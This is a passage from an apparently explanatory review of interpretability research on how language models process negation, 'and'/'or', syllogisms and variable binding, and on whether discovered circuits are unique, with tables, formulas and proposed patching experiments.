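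The two explanations are compatible, because a model repeats the original answer when support for it outweighs the effect of "not". Late heads could add to that support while the negation mechanism is too weak. Blocking late attention on the questions that Gemma failed would show how much each contributes.

### A problem with the evidence from GPT-2

An analysis of a much smaller model also points to a few attention heads, but its results are hard to interpret. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates. They measured the effect of negation on GPT-2 Small with the score

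$$\log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated}),$$

where $t$ is the same target word in both cases. The target might be "France", for example, after "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of".

Heads in layers 4 to 6, especially 5.11 and 4.4, had the largest effects on sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". Setting these heads' outputs to zero in the negated run raised the score, and inserting their activations from the affirmative run raised it further. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to respect the negation, so they conclude that the inserted activations carry an affirmative signal.

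This seems inconsistent with the formula. If every activation in the negated run came from the affirmative run, the two probabilities would be equal and the score would be 0. The average score for sentences about abilities was 0.96 before any intervention, so a patch that made the negated run more like the affirmative one should have lowered it. It is also unclear why a positive score counts as a failure, since "not" should make "France" less likely in the example above.

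Removing the heads had the opposite effect on xNot360, a set of 360 pairs of more natural sentences, where the average score fell from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads favour affirmative statements in the study's templates, so that removing them helps the model respect "not". But by the study's own scoring, removing the heads made the model worse on those templates. The change on xNot360 is also very small. The study shows that these heads affect the score on its templates more than randomly chosen heads do, but it does not show that they implement negation.

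### Whether two negations would cancel

In classical logic, "not" reverses a statement's truth value, so "not not A" is equivalent to A. A component that computes this truth function must respond differently to a statement that already contains a negation than to one that doesn't.

The mechanisms in Gemma seem more like a push away from the original answer. If a second "not" added the same direction to the residual stream, it would move the model further from "Madrid" instead of back towards it. Reducing attention to "Spain" a second time would not restore the answer either.

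Construction could make two negations cancel if the model first formed a representation of "not a gas" and then negated it. But the prompts in these studies contain only one negation, so they do not show whether a model can negate the result of an earlier negation. Al Mofael and colleagues list double negation among the subjects for future work.

An experimenter could test whether Yoon and colleagues' shared direction works as a switch or a push by adding it to the residual stream while the model processes a question that already contains "not". The model should return to "Madrid" if the direction is a switch, and "Madrid" should become even less likely if it is a push. The experimenter could then ask whether "It is not true that Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true, to see whether the model treats a second "not" in the text the same way.

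### Changing a fact or changing the connective

Patching experiments on "and" and "or" seem to give opposite results, mainly because they used different counterfactual prompts. Chen and colleagues found that patching the connectives in Qwen3-8B had almost no effect, whereas *A Implies B* found heads in Gemma-2-27B that attend to these words and strongly affect the answer.

In one of Chen and colleagues' pairs, A is true and B is false in the original, and C is defined as "not A or not B". The counterfactual makes B true and leaves the formula unchanged. The Gemma experiment instead kept the facts and exchanged "and" and "or". Both kinds of change are possible for the puzzle with the rule "A or B implies C":

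| | Original | Facts swapped | Connective changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A or B implies C | A or B implies C | A and B implies C |
| Facts | A is true, B is false | A is false, B is true | A is true, B is false |
| Right first letter | A | B | B |
| Effect of patching the connective at the input | | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of patching both truth values at the input | | 1 | 0 |

Each change turns the correct first letter from A to B. When the facts change, the word "or" is the same in both prompts and comes before the facts, so its activations are identical in every layer and patching them cannot have any effect. When the connective changes, patching its vector at the input turns the original prompt into the counterfactual one, so the effect is exactly 1. The experimenter's choice of counterfactual alone therefore determines whether the connective looks irrelevant or decisive.

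Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. In Chen and colleagues' version with the facts first, the activations at "or" could differ, because that position can attend to the facts. The tiny effect of patching there suggests that the model does not store the relevant truth values at "or", though it may still use the word.

To find the heads in Gemma-2-27B, the researchers used only puzzles about the rule with the connective, in which one condition was true and the other false. The only correct first letter was then the letter of the true condition for "or" and of the false condition for "and". Many of the heads that had an effect move information or choose the letter. Heads 23.13 and 23.31 also attended to the connective, along with the relevant rule and facts. They did not show this pattern when the question was about the rule without a connective.

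These two heads had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads, which select the first letter. Two earlier heads, 20.16 and 22.13, strongly affected that pair and also attended to the connective. The researchers think the earlier pair passes information to the later pair about which connective the rule contains.

Heads 23.13 and 23.31 are the best candidates so far for where "and" and "or" affect a model's reasoning, but they do not necessarily compute a truth function, because a model can choose the first letter before it has worked out whether C follows. The experiment also leaves out the case where A and B are both true, so it cannot distinguish "or" from exclusive "or". A better test would include all four combinations of truth values and patch these heads just before the model states whether C is true.

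### Repeating a word after "or"

A model can also produce the right word after "or" without applying any logical operation. According to the truth table, "France or Spain or Germany or France" means the same as "France or Spain or Germany", so the second "France" is redundant. But the repetition sounds natural after a sentence such as "Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France." *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studies how people and language models complete such lists.

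After this kind of context, 72.3% of people repeated the first country, compared with 28.2% after a sentence that only listed the three countries and mentioned one of them twice. Twelve language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights generally showed the same contrast, though it was weaker in most of the smallest ones.

Boguraev and colleagues tested whether the models distinguished the two occurrences of "France" by using a context with two subjects, physics and mathematics, followed by a list in which "France" was linked once to each. They copied the activations from each "France" in the list into a later "France" that could belong to either subject. Activations from the "France" linked to physics made "physics" a more likely continuation, and those from the other made "math" more likely. The word was the same in both cases, so the activations must also have carried information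 about the subject.

Induction heads then appear to copy the repeated word. In Llama-2-7B, nine heads that earlier researchers had identified as important for copying attended to the last "France" in the context when the model was about to repeat it, but not after the plain list.

The models repeated "France" less often when the context ended with "France or Germany" than when it ended with "Germany or France", and the heads attended to "France" less. In people, the order of the countries had a small effect that was not significant. The truth function of "or" does not depend on order, so the models' sensitivity to it suggests that they were matching a sequence of words.

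This mechanism may have little to do with "or". The plain list lacked both the connective and the two subjects of study, so the comparison cannot show which matters. Replacing every "or" with "and" would change only the connective. If the same heads still copied "France", they would be completing a pattern regardless of the connective.

None of these experiments tests the inferential use of "or". An experimenter could give a model the premises "Anna or Ben is at home" and "Anna is not at home", then ask who is at home. But a model that suppressed "Anna" and named the other person would answer "Ben" without using the first premise. A useful counterfactual would replace the first premise with "Anna or Ben has the key". Ben would still be the only other person mentioned, but it would no longer follow that he is at home.

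### Reading exclusive "or" with a probe

Linear probes can make a model seem to have computed connectives it has no obvious use for. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks reported that probes could read the exclusive "or" of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features from language models. A linear probe cannot calculate exclusive "or" from the two features alone, so the finding suggested that the models had already combined them. His report started a debate about whether the models used the result.

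The debate matters for "not", because the truth of a statement that may contain "not" is an exclusive "or":

| Statement | Is the city named the capital? | Does it contain "not"? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | no | no | no |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | no | yes | yes |

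A statement is true when exactly one of the two middle columns is "yes". A probe trained only on the first two statements cannot distinguish a statement's truth from the association between Madrid and Spain. It could learn either, and its answers on the last two statements would be opposite depending on which it learned. Marks's results raised the concern that probes for truth may fail in this way when the data change.

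A probe can succeed even if the model never learned to combine the two features. Suppose a neuron with arbitrary weights computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7x - 0.4y + 0.1)$. A probe that reads x, y and f can calculate exclusive "or" exactly:

| x | y | f | (20f − 11x + 5y − 2)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

There is nothing special about these weights. Any function of x and y on these four inputs has the form

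$$f = a + bx + cy + dxy.$$

For a linear function, $d$ is 0. Here $d$ is −0.3 because the ReLU turns a negative number into zero for one of the four inputs. Whenever $d$ is not 0, a probe can subtract the other terms, recover $xy$ and calculate exclusive "or" as $x + y - 2xy$. A random layer contains many such neurons, and Hänni and colleagues' result extends this to many pairs of features at once.

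Noise from other features would make a single neuron unreliable in a real model, but a probe can combine thousands of neurons. A useful baseline is therefore the same probe's accuracy on a model with random weights. If the probe is no more accurate on the trained model, it provides no evidence that training produced the combination. Even if it is more accurate, later layers may not use the information it detects.

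Patching the direction that the probe found would test this. An experimenter could ask whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true and, in one layer, replace only the value along that direction with its value from another statement. The model's answer should then depend on what the direction represents:

| Statement that supplies the value | Direction represents whether the city is the capital | Direction represents "not" | Direction represents exclusive "or" |
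|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of Spain | false | true | false |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | true | false | false |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | false | false | true |

The patch must be limited to this one direction. The full activations could carry both features separately, so patching them could produce the last column even if the model had not yet combined the features. If the probe can read the direction but the model does not use it, the answer should remain "true" in all three rows.

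## Whether the mechanism follows form or content

A rule of inference applies whatever its letters stand for, but most of the circuit experiments used only letters. To test whether a model follows an argument's form, researchers fill the same form with words, so that what the model has learned about the world can conflict with what follows from the premises. They mostly use syllogisms, arguments in which two premises link three classes of things.

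The syllogism "all pilots are people, and all people are blond, so all pilots are blond" is valid, but its conclusion is unbelievable. The conclusion of "all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays" is believable, but the syllogism is invalid because it's possible that none of the essay writers are students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the form the same, but people are much less likely to accept the conclusion that some students are professors.

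Syllogisms are closely related to modus ponens. "All people are blond" works like the conditional "if x is a person, x is blond" for any x. The argument about pilots therefore amounts to two uses of modus ponens on an arbitrary pilot.

### A bias that people and models share

In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though less often. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave newly written syllogisms to people and to five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

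The size of this content effect depended on the task. People and models nearly always chose "seas are smaller than puddles" to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", and Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of content on accuracy in this task. The effect was larger in a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7. Many people choose the 3 instead of the 7, as if the rule also required every 3 to have a D behind it. More people solve the puzzle when the rule is realistic, such as that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21. The models were generally better than people at Wason's puzzle, but several of them also did better with realistic rules.

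Newer models still show the bias when they answer directly. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights on syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. With $A$ for accuracy, they measure the content effect as

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}})\big].$$

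A value of 1 means that verdicts depend entirely on believability. For Qwen2.5-32B, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Syllogism | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 |

Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 after written reasoning.

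Writing out the steps doesn't always help this much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often had the same bias as direct ones. For example, models treated the fact that birds are not cows as a reason to call an argument invalid. The disagreement may be due to that experiment's limit of 512 tokens per answer, or to differences in models and prompts.

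A model can have a content effect of zero and still reason badly. A model that called every argument valid would score 0, because its accuracy would not depend on believability. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition in judging syllogisms, therefore combines accuracy and content effect (CE) in one score. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), this score is accuracy divided by $1 + \ln(1 + CE)$.

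### Suppressing the middle term

These tests measure only answers. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 345 million weights. The model reads "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and should continue with C. B is the middle term, which links the premises but does not appear in the conclusion. An answer counts as correct if the model scores C higher than B.

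At first the model favours B, because the prompt already contains "A are B" and heads that continue repeated sequences copy B to the last position. Meanwhile, four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 detect at the second B that the letter has occurred before. At the position of C, head 11.10 then attends most to the second B. Kim and colleagues multiplied this head's weights by the vocabulary matrices and found that attending to any letter lowers that letter's score. The head therefore writes something like "not B" into the residual stream at C. Later heads bring C and the suppression of B to the last position, and the model's preference shifts from B to C.

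They found these heads with two kinds of counterfactual prompt. One replaced the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", which breaks the link between the premises. The other replaced every letter to trace how the model carries letters to the end of the prompt. Performance fell when they removed the circuit, and recovered when they kept its heads and replaced all other heads' outputs with averages. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters and with "Each ... is" instead of "All ... are".

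Treating B as the wrong answer is a problem because "All A are B" is one of the premises and therefore follows from them. The test measures whether the model ranks a new conclusion above a repeated premise, not whether it distinguishes valid conclusions from invalid ones. The prompt with D is more informative because B is then the only valid completion. Head 11.10 responds to this change, so it helps the model detect whether the premises share a term.

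However, a syllogism's premises can share a term without making it valid. In "All A are B. All C are B", the premises share B, but it does not follow that all A are C. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so their results do not show whether the model would accept this fallacy.

The results for the valid forms suggest that the mechanism depends on the order of the letters. Grouping Kim and colleagues' figures by that order gives:

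| Order of letters in the premises | Forms | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ... B, then B ... C | 4 | 47% | 18–67% |
| A ... B, then C ... B | 4 | 11% | 4–24% |
| B ... A, then B ... C | 4 | 57% | 22–84% |
| B ... A, then C ... B | 3 | 48% | 24–68% |

The circuit could explain the low scores in the second row. The first premise has the order "A ... B", which encourages the model to repeat B. But C comes before the second B, and a position cannot attend to later ones, so head 11.10 cannot suppress B from the position of C. In the last row C also comes too early, but the first premise does not have the order that encourages repeating B. This explanation omits the effect of "no" and "not", which also matter. The four forms with at least 60% accuracy contain no negation, and they are the forms for which Kim and colleagues found the circuit both necessary and sufficient and the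 average preference for C positive.

Llama-3.2-1B and two of EleutherAI's Pythia models showed a similar suppression pattern, but this did not guarantee correct answers. Pythia-1B chose C on only 30% of the letter problems, while Llama-3.2-1B chose it every time. Two small Qwen2.5 models instead suppressed the middle term at the last position. The smallest Pythia models had no stable mechanism.

### From letters to words

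Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. Some syllogisms had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", and others had a false premise, like the one about blond pilots. Removing the letter circuit harmed performance on both sets, so the model uses these heads for words too. But keeping only the circuit restored performance on the syllogisms with true premises and not on those with a false one.

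Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the syllogism. Replacing "men" should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans", since the link from humans to mortality does not mention men. When the terms were letters, the change made no difference on average to the right answer's lead. When they were words, the lead fell by an average of 0.66, about three times its original size, though the effect varied widely between syllogisms. They conclude that knowledge from training enters through additional heads and contaminates the circuit.

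The evidence from false premises has the same weakness as the letter test. In the blond pilots example, the model chooses between "blond" and "people". Both conclusions follow from the premises, but only "All pilots are people" is true, so a model that picks "people" has still chosen a valid conclusion. The experiment shows that beliefs influence which valid conclusion a model prefers. It would need to include invalid arguments to show that beliefs make a model misjudge validity.

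### The directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues examined models' internal activations as the models judged syllogisms, some of them invalid. They gave each model two tasks: to decide whether a syllogism was valid, and to decide whether a single statement, such as "All evergreens are pines", was true. At each layer, they used the difference-in-means method to build two steering vectors from the residual stream at the last position before the answer. The validity vector is the average activation for "valid" answers minus the average for "invalid" answers, and the plausibility vector is the average for "true" minus the average for "false". They grouped the activations by the model's own answers, so an invalid syllogism that the model accepted counted as "valid".

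They then tried to reverse the models' verdicts by adding the validity vector when a model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracting it when the model was about to answer "valid". Doing this in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B changed nearly every verdict, while doing it in early layers changed almost none. The plausibility vector had the same effect on judgements of truth. A single direction at each of these late layers was enough to control each judgement.

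The validity and plausibility vectors were similar. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, their average cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the layers where steering worked. Vectors for two other decisions, whether a request is harmful and which of two categories is broader, had cosine similarities with the validity vector between −0.17 and 0.13. The fact that both tasks ask for one of two answers therefore does not by itself explain why the validity and plausibility vectors are similar.

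Each vector could also change the other judgement. In some late layers, adding the plausibility vector turned most verdicts of "invalid" into "valid", and the validity vector turned "false" into "true". This held in nine of the ten models. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the most effective layers changed about half the verdicts.

Simple geometry explains much of this result. Suppose that, measured along the validity direction, the average "invalid" activation lies at 0, the average "valid" one lies at 1, and the answer changes at 0.5. Adding a plausibility vector of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the validity direction moves a typical "invalid" activation to 0.6, which is enough to change the answer. The cross-steering confirms that the model uses what the two directions have in common, but it is not independent evidence that the model confuses the two concepts.

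Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared how similar the vectors were with how large the content effect was, across 57 combinations of model and prompt. After they controlled for whether the model wrote out its reasoning, a cosine similarity 0.1 higher was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher.

### Reaching a verdict and reporting it

The validity vector is derived from late layers, just before the answer, using the model's own judgments of validity, whether right or wrong. It therefore represents which answer the model is about to give, and a direction can represent an answer without playing any part in reaching it. Changing the answer at that point does not show how earlier layers compared the premises with the conclusion.

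Written reasoning gives another reason to think the direction represents a verdict already reached. After the models had reasoned in writing, the content effect largely disappeared, even though their validity and plausibility vectors were about as close as before and each still changed the other judgement. If that closeness were enough to cause the bias, the bias should have persisted. Perhaps the written steps had already determined the verdict, and the last position only encoded it. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain why written reasoning reduces the bias.

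The answer words may also make the two directions more similar, because "valid" and "true" are close in meaning. To separate the verdict from the word, one could have the model answer X for "valid" and Y for "invalid", then swap the letters. A direction would reverse after the swap if it encoded the next word, but stay the same if it encoded the verdict.

Finding where a model works out validity requires an earlier patch that changes only the form. "All pilots are people" and "all people are blond" imply that all pilots are blond. If the second premise becomes "all blond things are people", the conclusion no longer follows, but it is just as unbelievable as before. Patching activations at the second premise, layer by layer, would therefore trace the effect of form alone on the verdict.

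Bertolazzi and colleagues also used their activations to correct the bias. They subtracted the average activation over the plausibility prompts from the average over the validity prompts, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The added vector is the same for every syllogism, so it contains no information about which ones are valid. The model made nearly as many mistakes, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

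For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% needs checking because it may have been copied by mistake. The main results give the same figure for the model's accuracy with written reasoning, but the appendix gives 98.5% for that accuracy. The researchers also chose the layer for each correction by how well the correction worked there.

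To address the bias, the system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates each statement into a logical formula and passes the formulas to a theorem prover, which decides whether the argument is valid. Believability cannot influence the prover, but the neural network no longer carries out the inference.

### Variables in Llama-3-70B

A mechanism that follows form needs a way to handle whatever A stands for. One way is to bind a variable, which means linking a role, such as the condition of a rule, to the word that fills it in the current prompt. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for such variables in Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta.

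The task asks the model to continue a pattern of random words, so associations between the words don't help. The model might see "cup dog cup" and "tree lamp tree", followed by the unfinished "river stone". These examples follow the pattern ABA, so the next word is "river". If the examples had been "cup dog dog" and "tree lamp lamp", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "stone". Llama-3-70B was right 95% of the time.

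Yang and colleagues identified three families of attention heads:

| Heads | Layers | What they do in the ABA example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | at the second "cup", attend to the first and record its place in the pattern |
| Symbolic induction | middle | at the end of the prompt, attend to the last word of each example and predict "same as the first word" |
| Retrieval | late | attend to the first word of the unfinished example and copy "river" |

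They separated roles from words by patching between two prompts. One example and the unfinished part are enough to show how the test works:

| | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | ABA | ABB |
| Example | cup dog cup | dog cup cup |
| Unfinished part | river stone | stone river |
| Right answer | river | river |

Both examples end in "cup", and both prompts have the answer "river". But "river" is the first word of the unfinished part in the ABA prompt and the second in the ABB prompt. Yang and colleagues took the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads at the last word of each example in the ABB prompt and inserted them into the ABA prompt. This shifted the model's output towards "stone", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. That should happen if the heads carry the role "second word", because "stone" is the second word of the unfinished part in the ABA prompt.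 If they had carried the word "river", the answer would have stayed the same.

The same patch on the symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt also moved the preference towards "stone". To find the retrieval heads, which carry a word instead of a role, the researchers kept the pattern the same and exchanged only the last two words. Removing the most influential heads of any family quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Removing the least influential heads in the same layers had this effect only after nearly all the heads in the model were gone.

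This resembles the patch that separated the matching network from the table network by moving a match signal into a new prompt without its letter. It is stronger evidence of generality than any of the implication circuits provided, although the two prompts still used the same words. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which match the words themselves. Across all heads, the scores for the two behaviours had a correlation of only 0.13.

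The variables were not completely abstract. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads depended mostly on the role, but they were also somewhat more similar when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this remaining dependence on the word might explain some content effects. This is plausible but untested, since random words give the model no beliefs that could conflict with the pattern.

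### The training data behind the variables

To find out what makes such heads emerge, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. At the third word of the example, they subtracted the average activation for one pattern and added the average for the other. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that the other pattern requires. A high flip rate means that the network represents the pattern in a way that works for any words. The table shows how it varied with the training data:

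| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words used in only one role | all | about 0% | none | 98% |

Some networks answered new prompts correctly without such a representation. With 100 words and two patterns, they reached the 95% accuracy threshold while the flip rate was still 5%. The last row of the table comes from a test in which half of the restricted words appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. Even when every word was restricted, the networks were nearly perfect on new prompts that kept the same roles. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with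 larger vocabularies still succeeded. Networks with small vocabularies also eventually developed a high flip rate if training continued long after they became accurate.

The transformer design mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher when Li and Webb removed features that might help a transformer handle variables, such as separate weights for queries, keys and values. Even a network of only MLP layers, with no attention, reached 100%, though it learned the task more slowly. Li and Webb do not know how this network represents the variables.

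Li and Webb's transformers developed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces of the residual stream and rotated these from layer to layer, so that the right word ended up where the output weights could read it. Li and Webb suspect that symbolic induction and retrieval heads need a greater variety of patterns, or more uncertainty about which pattern applies.

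The training data had a similar effect in a second task. After a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall". It gives each person and the matching attribute a shared internal label, and swapping the labels makes it answer with the other person's attribute. When words could appear in any role during training, the swap worked every time, but it worked only 44% of the time when each word had a fixed role.

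Ordinary text probably restricts words in a similar way. "All dogs are mammals" is a natural sentence, while "all mammals are dogs" hardly ever occurs outside logic exercises. Bertolazzi and colleagues similarly conjecture that the content effect arises because valid arguments in the training text usually have true premises, which leaves models with few examples where validity and truth differ. Li and Webb's results make this conjecture more credible, but nobody has yet trained a language model on text with more valid arguments from false premises to see whether its validity and plausibility directions separate.

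### Why binding is not yet modus ponens

Modus ponens needs variable binding. Given "if K then R" and "K", a network has to treat K as the condition and R as the conclusion, match the fact to the condition, and retrieve R. Without some form of binding, it would need a stored entry for each pair of letters, as the table network does. The heads in Llama-3-70B can do this kind of work, since they compare words, track roles and fetch the word that fills a role.

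But a network can use the same bindings to commit a fallacy. Given "if K then R" and "R", it can again bind K as the condition and R as the conclusion, match the fact to the conclusion, and retrieve K. This affirms the consequent, even though both letters are bound correctly. Lampinen and colleagues describe abstract reasoning as systematic operations over variables that can stand for anything. On that description, binding provides the variables, and modus ponens is one operation on them.

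In the pattern task, the model learns from the examples which operation to perform. After "cup dog cup", it repeats the first word, and after "cup dog dog", the second. Neither pattern is more valid than the other. In an argument, the word "if" has to determine the operation, whatever examples came before. Suppose a prompt contains two solved examples that affirm the consequent, followed by "if K then R" and "R":

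| | Rule | Fact | Answer in the examples | Pattern of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | if K then R | K | R | A B A B |
| Affirming the consequent | if K then R | R | K | A B B A |

A mechanism that only continues patterns would learn either row equally well and answer K in the second. If a model instructed to accept only what follows logically did not answer K, despite the examples, something other than binding must have prevented that answer. Patching between that prompt and one with the pattern A B B A but without "if" could then show which components respond to the conditional.

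## Whether a circuit that has been found is the one the network uses

More than one circuit might produce the same behaviour, although researchers who find one usually call it "the" circuit. The 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B restored 94% of the model's preference between two rules, but nobody checked whether a different set of heads would have done as well. Even if only one set works, more than one algorithm might describe what it computes.

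These problems are easiest to study in networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny MLPs on connectives such as "and" and exclusive "or", and counted the explanations that passed the field's usual tests.

### From circuit to algorithm and back

In most of the studies of pretrained models, researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then work out what algorithm it computes. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that answered every problem correctly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fitted the neuron's activations.

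An analyst can also start with a formula and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match with an interchange intervention, the analyst patches the activation that supposedly holds an intermediate value from one run into another, and makes the same swap in the formula. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the formula give the same output, and a mapping is valid if this accuracy is 100%.

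Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed exclusive "or". It contained 85 sub-networks that could compute the function on their own, and each could be labelled consistently in about 536 ways on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and searching for it in the network. They tested only two formulas this way and found 159 valid mappings.

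Some of these explanations hardly differ. A sub-network that gives the right answers may still do so after the analyst adds a neuron that contributes nothing. Each such addition counts as a new circuit and gives the analyst another neuron to label.

### Two formulas worked by hand

For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas equivalent to exclusive "or". Four had valid mappings. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", two of the four are

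$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big).$$

The left-hand formula checks that A and B are not both true and that at least one is. The right-hand formula checks whether both are true or neither is, and reverses the result:

| A | B | Not both | At least one | Left-hand formula | Both | Neither | Right-hand formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
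| true | true | false | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | false | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | false | true | false |

Suppose A and B are both false, and we replace one intermediate value with its value from a run where only A is true. In the left-hand formula, "at least one" becomes true while "not both" stays true, so the output becomes true. In the right-hand formula, "neither" becomes false while "both" stays false, so the output also becomes true. The two formulas will agree after every such swap because they describe the same procedure with opposite labels: "neither" is the negation of "at least one", and "both" is the negation of "not both".

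The other two valid formulas compute exclusive "or" or its negation, then combine it again with "at least one" or "neither", which does not change the result. All four therefore rely on the same two facts about the inputs, and they differ much less than one might expect of four separate formulas.

The labels for single neurons conflict more seriously. One sub-network of the same network had 24 consistent labellings. In half of them, the first neuron of the first hidden layer means "not both" and the second means "neither". In the other half, the meanings are swapped. This is possible because each neuron's activation falls as the number of true inputs rises. For the first neuron, activations above a cut-off of −0.003 mean "not both", and activations above a cut-off of 0.321 mean "neither". We cannot tell from recorded activations which cut-off matters to the next layer.

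Interventions narrowed the possibilities more than recorded activations did. In every valid mapping of the four formulas, the second neuron held "both" or its negation, and the first or third held "at least one" or its negation. The comparison is not exact, because the labels came from one sub-network and the interventions used the whole network. But it suggests that interventions can settle some disagreements that recorded activations do not.

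### Larger networks and language models

Larger networks allowed more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of valid mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. Training a network on several connectives at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four connectives. Language models perform many tasks, which may limit the number of explanations, but they also have far more components.

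Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a pretrained model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) instead tests every subset of a neuron group that a typical study would report, in models from three families answering questions in ordinary language. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

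### When two descriptions are rivals

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They also consider the reply that incompatibility does not matter as long as each explanation predicts the network's behavior and helps control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results.

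A good argument for this reply is that if two mappings both predict the network's output after every intervention they cover, they cannot disagree about an intervention they share. Both can therefore be true descriptions of what the network would do. They conflict only when an analyst claims that one is the algorithm and the other is not.

Modus ponens has an equivalent of this kind. "If A then B" has the same truth table as "not A or B", so an analyst could describe a network as applying modus ponens to the conditional or as ruling out "not A" and keeping B. If the two descriptions differ only in their labels, they describe the same computation, and no intervention can distinguish them.

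Patching between arguments gives different results in the table network and the matching network from the earlier thought experiment. The claim that a network has a general mechanism for modus ponens therefore competes with a distinct explanation, which an experiment can rule out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the related question of whether two models share an interpretation, with a method that doesn't require interpreting either model first.

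### How any network can match any algorithm

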